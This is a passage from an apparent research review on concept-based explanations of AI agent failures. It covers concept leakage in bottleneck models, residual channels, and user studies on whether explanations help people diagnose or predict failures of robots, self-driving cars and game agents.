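Each concept added to the vocabulary to cover these failures needs a reliable detector and a reader who can recognise it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines both requirements. To test the first, the researchers explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, which are sets of labelled images used to connect concepts to a network. They then compared the concept names assigned to 123 of the classifier's neurons. The names were very different for 60 neurons, including one that was labelled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. A large vocabulary is therefore not enough if the labelled images differ from what the agent encounters.

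Concepts can also be harder to learn than the answers they are meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict concepts and answers, and scored them by normalised average precision, which adjusts for how common each label is. In scene classification, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In bird classification, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The concepts that best explained "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each was harder to learn than "bathroom".

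In a human study, 125 people either checked which concepts were present in an image or looked at example images for each class. They then guessed which of four scenes the classifier had predicted.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Median time per image (seconds) | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
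| Correct guesses of the classifier's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Longer lists of concepts took participants more time and did not improve their guesses, which were barely better than guesses made from examples. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the researchers recommend staying below about 32.

Recognition matters even more for descriptions that combine concepts. If people notice each condition independently at these rates, they will notice both glare and a wet road 51% of the time with a list of 8 concepts and 32% with a list of 32. A method can search a longer vocabulary and show the reader only the two or three concepts in the final description. But doubling the vocabulary roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so more pairs will fit the failures by chance.

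### Asking people and models for more concepts

A user can supply a missing concept if the labelling is manageable. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) tests a system for this in a simplified version of Minecraft. The user wants the agent to stay out of a storage area, but the vocabulary has no concept for that area. It does have one for picking up a broken ladder, and the user tells the system that the agent must be in the storage area to do this. The system finds the moments just before the agent gets the ladder, adds nearby states, and asks the user to label these likely examples of the missing concept. It then trains a detector on the labels and keeps the concept so that later users don't have to repeat the labelling.

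This saves the user from labelling random states, in which a rare concept would hardly ever appear. But the user must know which concept is missing and how it relates to one already in the vocabulary. That is reasonable to expect for a preference, since people know what they want. It is the hard part of describing an unexplained failure, though, because someone who already suspected the wet road would have most of the description.

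Language models can propose concepts without a user. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this works only for concepts that people can put into words and existing models have learned, so it may not work in specialised fields. Skirzyński and colleagues tested automation on their robots, where an ordinary network reached 88%.

| Source of the bottleneck's concepts | Accuracy | After correcting every concept |
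|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Features visible in the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same features, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Proposed by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The bottleneck was less accurate with automated concepts, and correcting those concepts made it worse, which the researchers attribute to leakage. Newer models may propose and label concepts better than these did. One bad detector can also go unnoticed in an average. A language model that corrected concepts from the pictures was right about 80% of the time, the same as a simulated expert, but its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The model's corrections achieved only 11% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for the expert's.

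### Discovering concepts from data

Yeh and colleagues learn concept directions from the network's activations instead of using a proposed list of concepts. Training favours directions that raise the completeness score and whose closest image patches or phrases resemble one another. In a test on artificial images with 15 shapes, five of which mattered, people identified all five from the patches. With four other methods, they found 2.8 to 3.9 on average.

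A person still has to name the discovered concepts. Of the four found in film reviews, one is clearly harsh criticism, since its frequent words include "worst", "awful" and "waste". Another has "movies", "like", "see" and "love", which don't suggest a clear name. Yeh and colleagues note that if concepts score highly but make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

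The search also optimizes completeness for the task, and a concept that matters only in rare failures adds little to that. Searching for concepts that predict failures would address this, but it requires enough failures to learn from, and an agent that fails in 2% of runs produces only about 20 in 1,000.

### Leaving room for what has no name

The last remedy leaves the vocabulary incomplete and adds a residual channel, a set of unnamed units that can carry whatever the concepts miss. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a 20-unit channel by cutting a bird vocabulary from 112 concepts to 22 and an animal vocabulary from 85 to 9.

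| Accuracy | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Bottleneck with hard scores | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Bottleneck with residual channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The residual channel makes little difference when the concept vocabulary is complete, but it recovers about 20 percentage points of accuracy or more when the vocabulary is incomplete. A simple classifier given the correct values of the nine animal concepts reached only 76.2% accuracy, so the unnamed units must account for much of the residual model's accuracy.

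These units can also make corrections pointless, because the network may decide from them and ignore the named concepts. The model therefore learns how the two vary together. If someone corrects a concept's score from *c* to *c*′, the expected value of an unnamed unit *r* changes by

(cov(*r*, *c*) / var(*c*)) (*c*′ − *c*).

If the covariance is half the variance, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the unit by 1. Training also penalises wrong answers that the model gives after all the concepts have been corrected. Without that penalty, the accuracy of a version with 500 unnamed units hardly changed, however many concepts the researchers corrected. With the penalty, corrections worked about as well with 500 units as with 20.

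Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with unnamed units alongside its named concepts explains no less than a pure bottleneck. In a test on bird species, a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the bottleneck, and both gave the reader the same 22 concepts. The named concepts also kept their role, since on average 4.3 of the five most influential units for each species were the same in both models.

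That is a good reason to use the more accurate model, but it doesn't add the missing concept to the vocabulary. If the residual channel carries the information about wet roads, the agent may fail less often, but "wet road" still can't appear in a description of its remaining failures. Marcou and colleagues leave the interpretation of the unnamed units to future work. The reader can at least tell that the unnamed information is in the residual channel. In a bottleneck without one, training rewards the model for encoding that information in the scores of the named concepts, where it is hidden from the reader.

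## Concept scores that carry information beyond their names

Leakage means that a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Gaps in the vocabulary are a common cause. A failure description based on such a score can give the wrong reason for the failure.

### A cyclist who wasn't there

Suppose a driving policy has a score for "cyclist" but none for "wet road", and it brakes when the cyclist score is above 0.20. In its training recordings, human drivers braked when there was a cyclist or the road was wet.

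| | Dry road, no cyclist | Wet road, no cyclist | Cyclist present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Score rounded to 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision | drives on | brakes | brakes |
| Decision after correcting the score | drives on | drives on | brakes |

Suppose the car brakes on an empty wet road and another car hits it. The log shows that the cyclist score crossed the threshold, so an engineer writes "it braked for a cyclist". The score did cause the braking, but the description is false because the wet road raised the score.

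The usual checks don't expose the mistake. The detector's score, rounded to yes or no, is correct in all three columns. Setting the score to 0 stops the braking, which seems to confirm the description. The engineer would probably collect more pictures of cyclists, but storing the state of the road in the cyclist score would still be useful to the network.

Espinosa Zarlenga traces the discovery of leakage to two papers from 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al.) used saliency maps to show that an accurate concept detector may rely on more than the features of its concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al.) showed that graded scores let the decision layer use information about other concepts or about the answer.

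### Measuring leakage

The simplest sign of leakage is a network that is more accurate than its concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max(A_f − A_best, 0),

where A_f is the network's accuracy and A_best is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concept values. If there is a cyclist on 10% of trips and the road is wet on 20%, independently, someone who knows only about the cyclist can match the human drivers on 82% of trips. The leaky policy matches them on all trips, so Λ is 18 percentage points.

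This measure misses any leakage that doesn't raise accuracy above the limit, for instance because poor detectors cancel out the gain. It also can't detect leakage when the true concepts already determine the answer, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Kalampalikis and colleagues note that a network with a residual channel may exceed the limit legitimately.

Two other measures compare amounts of information. Concept-task leakage is the information that a score carries about the answer minus the information that the true concept carries. In the example, the true presence of a cyclist provides 0.21 bits about whether to brake and the score provides 0.86, so the leakage is 0.65 bits. Interconcept leakage is the same difference for information about another concept instead of the answer. If the vocabulary also included "rain", the cyclist score would carry some information about rain, even though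 cyclists in this example are equally common in all weather.

Skirzyński and colleagues computed both measures for four networks on their fictional robots, using the vocabulary with six kinds of foot. They also ran a more direct test, rounding each network's own concept answers to yes or no and feeding them back to it. For the cyclist, this would replace 0.30 with 0. The answer to "is there a cyclist?" would still be no, so if the decision changed, it had depended on information that the rounding removed.

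| How the network represents a concept | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score (ordinary bottleneck) | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| A vector | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| A probability distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Through an energy function | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based network looks almost free of leakage only because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the robot's type directly from the image without using its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't explain its decisions. The ordinary bottleneck's scores carry some extra information, but rounding them doesn't change its accuracy, so its decisions apparently don't depend on that information. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

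The rounding test has its own limitation, because a score of 0.30 may also reflect real uncertainty. If a blurred shape has a 30% chance of being a cyclist, braking is sensible, and rounding the score to 0 would wrongly suggest leakage.

A large drop in accuracy after concept scores are corrected is stronger evidence that the scores carry information beyond their names. Skirzyński and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck networks on photographs of 25 bird species, one with concept labels from people and one with labels that CLIP assigned automatically. Correcting every concept raised the first network's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered the second's from 84.8% to 44.5%. This was one training run, and the labels from people were noisy, but the second network was clearly not classifying birds by what its concepts mean.

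Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, measures leakage by giving each image, before training, the concept labels of another image picked at random. These labels provide no information about the image, so a network that decides by the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, guessing gives 1% accuracy. A bottleneck with hard scores reached 1.0%, but one with graded scores that imitate CLIP's judgements reached 65.3%, almost as high as with the real labels. The test requires training a new network, so it shows how much a design can leak but doesn't measure the leakage in a particular policy.

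### Why training a concept score doesn't keep it clean

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these networks learn. Training rewards a score *z* for making its concept *c* easy to predict, but does not penalise it for also carrying other information about the input *x*. The score could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept remained readable. In statistical terms, the score is sufficient for the concept but not minimal.

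Their remedy adds a prediction in the other direction, from the concept to the score. If the correct label is enough to predict the score, the score contains nothing else about the image, which they write as

I(*z*; *x* | *c*) = 0.

For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the raw score, before the network turns it into a probability, and a fixed target. The target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The cyclist scores of 0.10 and 0.30 correspond to raw scores of −2.2 and −0.85. Both should be −3, so their squared distances are 0.65 and 4.6, and the penalty pulls the wet-road score harder. As both approach −3, a probability of about 0.05, the difference between the wet-road and dry-road scores disappears. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small remaining differences harder to exploit.

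To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties of the images out of the vocabulary. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The first two datasets contain artificial scenes.

| | Leaked, no penalty | Leaked, weak penalty | Leaked, strong penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, weak penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
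|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |

The penalty eliminates the measured leakage in the artificial scenes but hardly reduces it in the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are more like what a robot's camera would produce. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still hard to remove completely on varied data.

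This measure also misses leakage in the Shapes3D result with a weak penalty. The task is to name an object's shape, and networks that decide from hard concept values reach about 30% accuracy. The network with the weak penalty reaches 100%, so its concept scores must carry information about the shape. The measured leakage is only 2.5% because the measure covers the colours of the floor and wall, not the shape.

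Concept scores can leak information even when it doesn't help with the task. The ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 7% of the uncertainty about an object's vertical position and 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, though neither property mattered to the tasks. A cyclist score might therefore vary with the camera angle even when the angle is irrelevant. This leakage can't be detected from concept accuracy, which on the birds was 96.3% without the penalty and 95.8% with the strong one.

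Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of task accuracy isn't a drawback, because it means the network relies less on unnamed information. That is reasonable if the aim is a readable network, but a policy that drops from 100% to 30% will have many failures the original never had.

Kalampalikis and colleagues instead let the designer specify which concepts may influence which outputs. This can block an irrelevant concept from affecting a decision, but it would not help with the cyclist, who is supposed to affect the braking.

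### Hard scores and latent classes

A cruder remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the decision layer. In the driving example, 0.10 and 0.30 both become 0, and the policy no longer brakes on empty wet roads. It then matches the human drivers on 82% of trips, down from 100%.

Many networks with hard scores draw yes-or-no values at random according to the probabilities, instead of rounding, and then average the resulting decisions. This keeps some of the information that rounding would remove. Over many draws, "cyclist" comes up 30% of the time on a wet road and 10% on a dry one. A car that takes the more likely action would drive on in both cases, but a cautious one that brakes at a 20% chance of needing to would brake on the wet road.

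Hard scores also ignore the fact that concepts occur together. Park's latent class model adds this by assuming a set of hidden classes, each a typical combination of concepts. The network gives an image a weight πₖ for each class *k*, and treats the concepts as independent within a class. When someone supplies a concept's true value, the weights become

πₖ′ = πₖ Lₖ / Σₗ πₗ Lₗ,

where Lₖ is the probability of that value in class *k*. Suppose a blurred image is equally likely to show a city street, where 90% of scenes have a bike lane and 40% a cyclist, or a motorway, where the figures are 10% and 2%. The chance of a cyclist is 21%. If someone confirms that there is a bike lane, the weight of the city street rises to 0.9 and the chance of a cyclist to 36%.

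| Accuracy | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | 67.5% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| Hard scores | 67.3% | 68.8% | 38.0% |
| Hard scores with latent classes | 72.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% |

Hard scores reduced accuracy only slightly here, and the latent classes more than made up for the loss. The latent classes also made corrections far more effective: after five corrections per bird, accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary hard scores. In the shuffling test on CIFAR-100, the latent class model's accuracy stayed at chance, so modelling how concepts occur together did not introduce new leakage. When 20% of the corrections were wrong, a version that allowed for such mistakes averaged 93.7% on the birds over the whole series of corrections, and no other model exceeded 84.0%.

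When correcting one concept also changes others, it is harder to describe why an agent failed. If confirming the bike lane makes the car brake, the cause may be the bike lane itself or the resulting increase in the predicted chance of a cyclist. To find out which, an engineer would have to hold the other concepts fixed.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful but opposes trying to eliminate it. Nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need, and a network that decides only from the true values of an incomplete list can't be accurate. Information from outside the list therefore has to reach the decision, and the question is whether it can do so without spoiling corrections.

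The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is that the network stores everything the answer needs beyond the named concepts in a residual part *R*, so that

I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*),

with *X* for the input, *C* for the true concepts and *Y* for the answer. The second is that what a concept itself contributes to the answer sits in the part of the network that a correction changes. A driving policy with benign leakage would keep the wet road in a separate unit, and correcting the cyclist score would leave that unit alone.

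To encourage this, training also penalises wrong answers given after someone has corrected all the concepts, as Marcou and colleagues do. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this penalty achieves the first condition, provided that corrections leave *R* intact and the decision layer is flexible enough. There is no such proof for the second condition, but the paper suggests that it holds because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a corrected concept from its existing location is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

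The experiments use the bird photographs with either all 112 concepts or a random 22 of them. A network counts as correctable here if its accuracy rises as someone corrects more concepts.

| Leaky network | 22 concepts | 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts as vectors, random corrections during training | correctable | correctable |
| Concepts as probability distributions, random corrections during training | correctable | correctable |
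| Single scores plus a few unnamed units | correctable | correctable |
| Single scores plus 500 unnamed units | not correctable | less than without leakage |
| Unbounded single scores, joint training | not correctable | less than without leakage |
| Concepts as vectors, no corrections during training | not correctable | barely |

These results show that corrections can work despite leakage. They also show that leakage interferes with correction much more when the vocabulary is incomplete, since every network in the table improved with corrections when it had all 112 concepts. The two vector networks differ only in whether training included random corrections, so the benefit of correction depends on how the decision layer learns as well as on how much the concepts leak.

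The penalty made the three networks that had failed with 22 concepts correctable. It even worked on an ordinary network with no concept layer. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of that network's neurons with correct concept values, without rewarding them for predicting those concepts. Corrections then improved the network's accuracy, and the neurons tracked their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81.

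The paper also examines whether leakage makes a network less interpretable. With the penalty, the network with 500 unnamed units detected its named concepts about as well as a bottleneck with minimal leakage (AUROC 0.937 against 0.939). On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of the five most influential units per species, close to the 4.5 shared by two separately trained bottlenecks. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

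The defence is weaker where the named score itself carries the leaked information, as it does for the cyclist. On an animal dataset with nine concepts, ordinary joint bottlenecks trained with the penalty were at first more accurate than a bottleneck with minimal leakage, but their accuracy fell as more scores were corrected. This happened because each correction replaced a score and erased the information that had leaked into it.

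### The right decision for the wrong stated reason

Most of this dispute concerns accuracy, before and after corrections. But a failure description makes a claim about the cause of a particular error, so it matters where the leaked information is. If the wet road has its own unnamed unit, the engineer would see in the accident log that the cyclist score was near zero and that an unnamed unit contributed to the braking. The engineer could write only "it braked for a reason outside the vocabulary", which is true and a reason to look for the missing concept, but little help with a repair. If the wet road is in the cyclist score, the engineer would find a specific and plausible cause in the log, a cyclist, but it would be false.

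For failure descriptions, leakage into separate units is preferable to the same amount of leakage into named scores. But having separate units doesn't prove that the named scores are free of leakage, so each named score still needs its own test. The overlap of 4.3 units shows only that the two networks give weight to the same concepts.

Leakage is most harmful when inputs differ from those in training. Suppose the city resurfaces its roads with dark asphalt that looks wet on camera. The cyclist score then rises to 0.30 on dry roads too, and the car brakes almost everywhere. The detector's yes-or-no outputs are still all correct, and the log still lists cyclists as the reason for braking.

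Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends leakage, supports its critics on this point. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), by Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, addresses corrections under such shifts, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites it for the warning that leakage may severely weaken those corrections. The later defence of leakage calls these safety concerns legitimate but doesn't try to rebut them. The model in the 2025 paper keeps leaked information in a residual part and randomly switches off some of it during training, which should stop the decision layer from relying on it too heavily.

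Separate units give a more accurate description but may make the network harder to correct. On the new asphalt, correcting the cyclist score to 0 stops a car with an ordinary bottleneck from braking, because it erases the false signal. In a network with a separate unit for wet roads, the same correction leaves that unit active, and the car still brakes.

The robots of Skirzyński and colleagues provide some direct evidence. Their network with vector concepts stored the shape of unfamiliar feet in a form that its decision layer had not learned to use. Across four training runs, before any correction, the network correctly classified 90% to 91% of robots with familiar feet but only 71% to 83% of robots with unfamiliar feet. In three of the runs, the shape of an unfamiliar foot affected the decision less than a quarter as much as the shape of a familiar one.

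An engineer should therefore change the scene as well as the score before blaming a concept for a failure. Setting the cyclist score to 0 stops the braking whether or not the description is true. Comparing empty roads that differ only in wetness would show that the car brakes without a cyclist, and would identify "wet road" as a concept missing from the vocabulary.

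## Whether descriptions help people anticipate robots, cars and game-playing agents

An accurate description of an agent's failures may not help people predict the next one. Researchers have to test the description on people to find out, but most user studies measure something other than prediction.

### Four outcomes

Take the robot that closes its gripper before reaching the bowl. Someone who has read that description might do any of the following:

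- predict a coming failure, by looking at a new table and judging whether the robot will miss;
- diagnose a failure that has happened, by watching a miss and recognising that the gripper closed too early;
- correct a false belief, such as the idea that the robot misses because the bowl is shiny;
- feel more or less trust in the robot.

An overseer needs to predict what the agent will do. The other outcomes may help with this but don't guarantee it. Someone who gives up the theory about shiny bowls, for example, still has to work out when the robot misses. An accurate description of a serious weakness ought to lower trust wherever the weakness matters, so higher trust isn't always an improvement.

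A test of prediction also needs runs that succeed, because otherwise people could get a perfect score by always expecting failure.

### Diagnosing a robot that has stopped

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied what a message should contain to help non-experts deal with a stalled robot. A simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and each run stopped for one of six reasons, such as an object being out of reach. Participants diagnosed six failures and suggested a fix for each without help, then did the same for twelve more with the type of message assigned to their group.

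| Group | Message when the object is hidden |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
| Failed action and context | It couldn't find the object because something hides it |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object |
| Failed action, context and history | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something hides it |

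The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved between the two stages. Among the 70 participants, messages with context improved diagnosis more than no explanation (p = 0.001) or messages without context (p = 0.014). They also helped people find the right fix more than no explanation did (p = 0.007).

The evidence for including history is weaker, because the reported gain is relative to no explanation and about half the people whose messages included history also received the context. Das and colleagues still recommend the fullest message, which also helped with internal faults that an onlooker can't see.

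In a second study, a neural network wrote the messages for failures in a simulated office. Participants who read them identified the cause more often than those who had no explanation (p = 0.0005), but the improvement in finding a fix was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers conclude that these messages work as well as hand-written ones, but with 12 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

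A message that mentions a hidden object almost states the diagnosis. The experiments therefore show that non-experts can understand and use such messages, which matters if they have to help the robot, but not that anyone could look at a kitchen and predict where the robot will stop.

### A true message that misled people

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a physical robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. An experimenter caused three kinds of failure, and the study compared three types of message about them. The "basic" message was only that the robot could not complete its task. The "reactive" message came after the failure and named the step that had failed. The "proactive" message came before the robot attempted the step and gave the reason it would fail.

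| Share who chose the right cause | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, the reactive message was that the robot couldn't pick a screw because it couldn't detect one. This was true, but 52% of those who heard it concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot had failed to see them. Only 5% of those who heard the basic message made that mistake. Someone who believed the robot had missed the screws might check the camera instead of refilling the bin.

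The proactive message was earlier and more informative, so the study can't separate the effects of timing and content. Das and colleagues found that messages with context helped even though the robot had already stopped, which suggests that content matters. The forecast in the proactive condition came from checks the developers had written into the robot's program, so participants didn't have to anticipate anything themselves.

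The study also measured confidence and trust on scales from 1 to 7. Confidence in the diagnosis averaged 5.2 with the basic message and 5.7 with the reactive one, although the average share of correct answers rose only from about 39% to 45%. Trust averaged 3.7 with the basic message, 4.1 with the reactive one and 4.5 with the proactive one, even though the robot failed in every video. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive systems partly because trust encourages people to adopt robots. Adoption may interest a manufacturer, but an overseer would want to know whether people trusted the robot in the right situations, which one overall rating can't measure.

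Higher trust is a common goal of such studies. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial with 70 people that measures how well they recognise the causes of a game agent's failures. One of its hypotheses is that explanations will also raise the participants' trust in the agent.

### Finding faults in a strategy game

Even a detailed explanation may not help people much if they don't know how to examine it. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked 65 experienced strategy-game players to find faults in an agent's reasoning. Everyone saw the same diagram of the moves the agent had considered, the game states it predicted and its estimated chances of winning. The diagram contained ten faults, including one where the agent expected two new soldiers from a building that can produce only one per round.

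Half the participants also followed a review procedure adapted from US Army debriefings. They wrote down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so and what it should change. They then worked through the diagram row by row and could label each problem.

| | Diagram alone | Diagram and review procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Recall of the ten faults | 0.08 | 0.23 |
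| Precision of the reports | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Without the procedure, players found less than a tenth of the faults, although all of them were in the diagram. The procedure nearly tripled recall. It also made players spend longer on the task and report more problems, and both probably account for some of the gain. Precision rose too, so players weren't simply reporting everything.

The players' labels are the part of the study closest to failure descriptions. Players whose labels used concepts from the game, arithmetic or AI, such as "nexus health" (the health of a player's base) or "bad prediction", tended to find more faults, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.54. Labels like "problem2" had a small negative correlation with success. Khanna and colleagues suggest that naming a pattern may help people explain it to themselves. It is also possible that players who understood the game better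 both chose better labels and found more faults.

This study is also about diagnosis. Participants predicted what the agent would buy before each decision they analysed, but the purpose was to get them thinking about its reasoning. A participant who notices that the agent wrongly expects a base to regain health has found a real error, but may not know in which games it will lead to a bad move.

### Learning to play from an agent's explanations

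*State2Explanation* compared participants' game scores before and after they watched an expert agent play, with or without explanations. It did not measure any of the four outcomes.

Seventy-five people took part in a study using Connect 4, a game in which players try to line up four tokens. Those who received concept explanations, such as "this move blocks the opponent's win", improved more than those who saw only the agent's moves or a numerical value for each possible move. The system that chose the explanations picked the wrong one about 14% of the time, but people improved about as much as they did with correct explanations.

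The second game, Lunar Lander, requires firing a spacecraft's engines many times a second. Among its 105 participants, full concept explanations did not significantly improve results over no explanation. People improved significantly only when the system both left out less urgent concepts and combined repeated steps, for instance by advising them to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. This version also beat the full explanations. A description that is correct at every step may therefore be too much to follow, and a monitor that displays concepts while a robot is moving could have the same problem.

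Like the explanations in the Sokoban study, these are lessons in how to play well, and they don't teach anyone when the agent loses.

### A concept layer in a self-driving car

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) tested concept explanations on a real self-driving car from the company Motional. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, adds a concept bottleneck to a planner that has already learned to drive. It works in four steps:

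1. The car's perception system turns data from cameras and lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, into a scene made up of objects.
2. The planner's neural network processes this scene.
3. CW-Net computes scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", from the network's internal activations.
4. The last stage of the planner uses these scores to choose a path, and a display shows them to the person in the driver's seat.

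The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and taught it to imitate the original planner's decisions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that its driving performance was within 1% of leading methods.

CW-Net takes objects as input, so it never has to find a cyclist in an image. Even so, its concepts had a recall of 77% and a precision of only 23%, meaning that when the display showed a concept, that concept was absent from the scene more than three times out of four. Precision was low partly because such concepts are rare.

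On the road, the researchers compared what the display showed with what the driver believed. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the team removed the cone. Tomov describes the planner as hallucinating a stopped vehicle because of its past training data.

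The detector's false alarm was useful here because it apparently reflected the planner's own mistake. Removing the cone showed that the driver was wrong, but it is weaker evidence for the new explanation, because the score might have reflected something else at that spot, just as a "cyclist" score can rise on wet roads. This uncertainty mattered less to someone who only needed to predict what the car would do next, since the display supported the correct prediction that it would stop with or without the cone.

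Another case involved parked cars. The researchers used a version of CW-Net that runs alongside the planner, so the concept scores don't affect which path the car takes. Like a probe, this version can show what information the network contains, but not why the car took that path.

### The concept that stayed silent

The most important warning was a low score for the concept "close to cyclist". The car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The driver became more cautious after noticing that the score stayed low.

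Later analysis confirmed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not set up this experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner was choosing paths that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system braked each time the car got too close, which made the planner look capable from outside.

The low score was informative because the planner's last stage decides from the concept scores. If the score for "close to cyclist" is low, that concept can't be the reason for stopping, however poor the detector is. This detector was very poor, with a precision close to zero. But the researchers needed the later analysis to conclude that the planner had no information about the cyclist, because a bad detector can miss something the network does represent, and the information might also have leaked into another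 score. The driver also had to notice that something was missing from the display, which was possible only because the cyclist was in plain view. An omission from the display would not warn drivers about a hazard they had overlooked.

### What the car studies tested

Kenny and colleagues then ran an online study with 120 people, who rated how far they agreed with the driver's false belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 for those who saw the explanations and 5.46 for those who didn't, so the explanations at least weakened the belief. This was a fairly easy test, since the display directly contradicted what the driver thought. Participants did not have to predict new failures, so the result doesn't show whether someone who no longer blames the cone can tell where the car will stop next.

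*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, includes online studies that tested whether people could predict the car's behaviour. MIT News reports that explanations significantly improved their predictions. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two of the studies. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and found that concepts helped people predict behaviour during surprising events as well.

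That comparison is stronger than one with no explanation, because both groups had something extra to look at. Of the concept studies here, this one also comes closest to what an overseer needs. However, predicting behaviour differs from predicting failure, since a car can brake unexpectedly for a good reason. The Rundown reports that a person was driving when the team recorded the scenes on public roads, so the recordings can't show the planner's own mistakes developing into failures. Drivers also needed time to interpret the scores, which they may not have in an emergency.

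### Predicting a robot's path from examples

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested prediction directly but used examples instead of concept descriptions. Participants learned how two simulated robots behave and then predicted the robots' paths in unfamiliar settings. One robot was a taxi that gained points for passing recharge stations and lost them for driving through mud. Some participants also had to correct wrong paths. Seeing these errors and explaining their own reasoning helped people remember the robot's behaviour over time. Participants who worked out what the robot was rewarded for and reasoned from there made the best predictions.

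A short description of a robot's goals might therefore help people more than a list of its movements, although Narayan did not test such a description. The robots in these lessons also followed the best possible policy for their rewards and would never take the wrong paths. An overseer has to predict a robot's real errors, which don't follow from its rewards.

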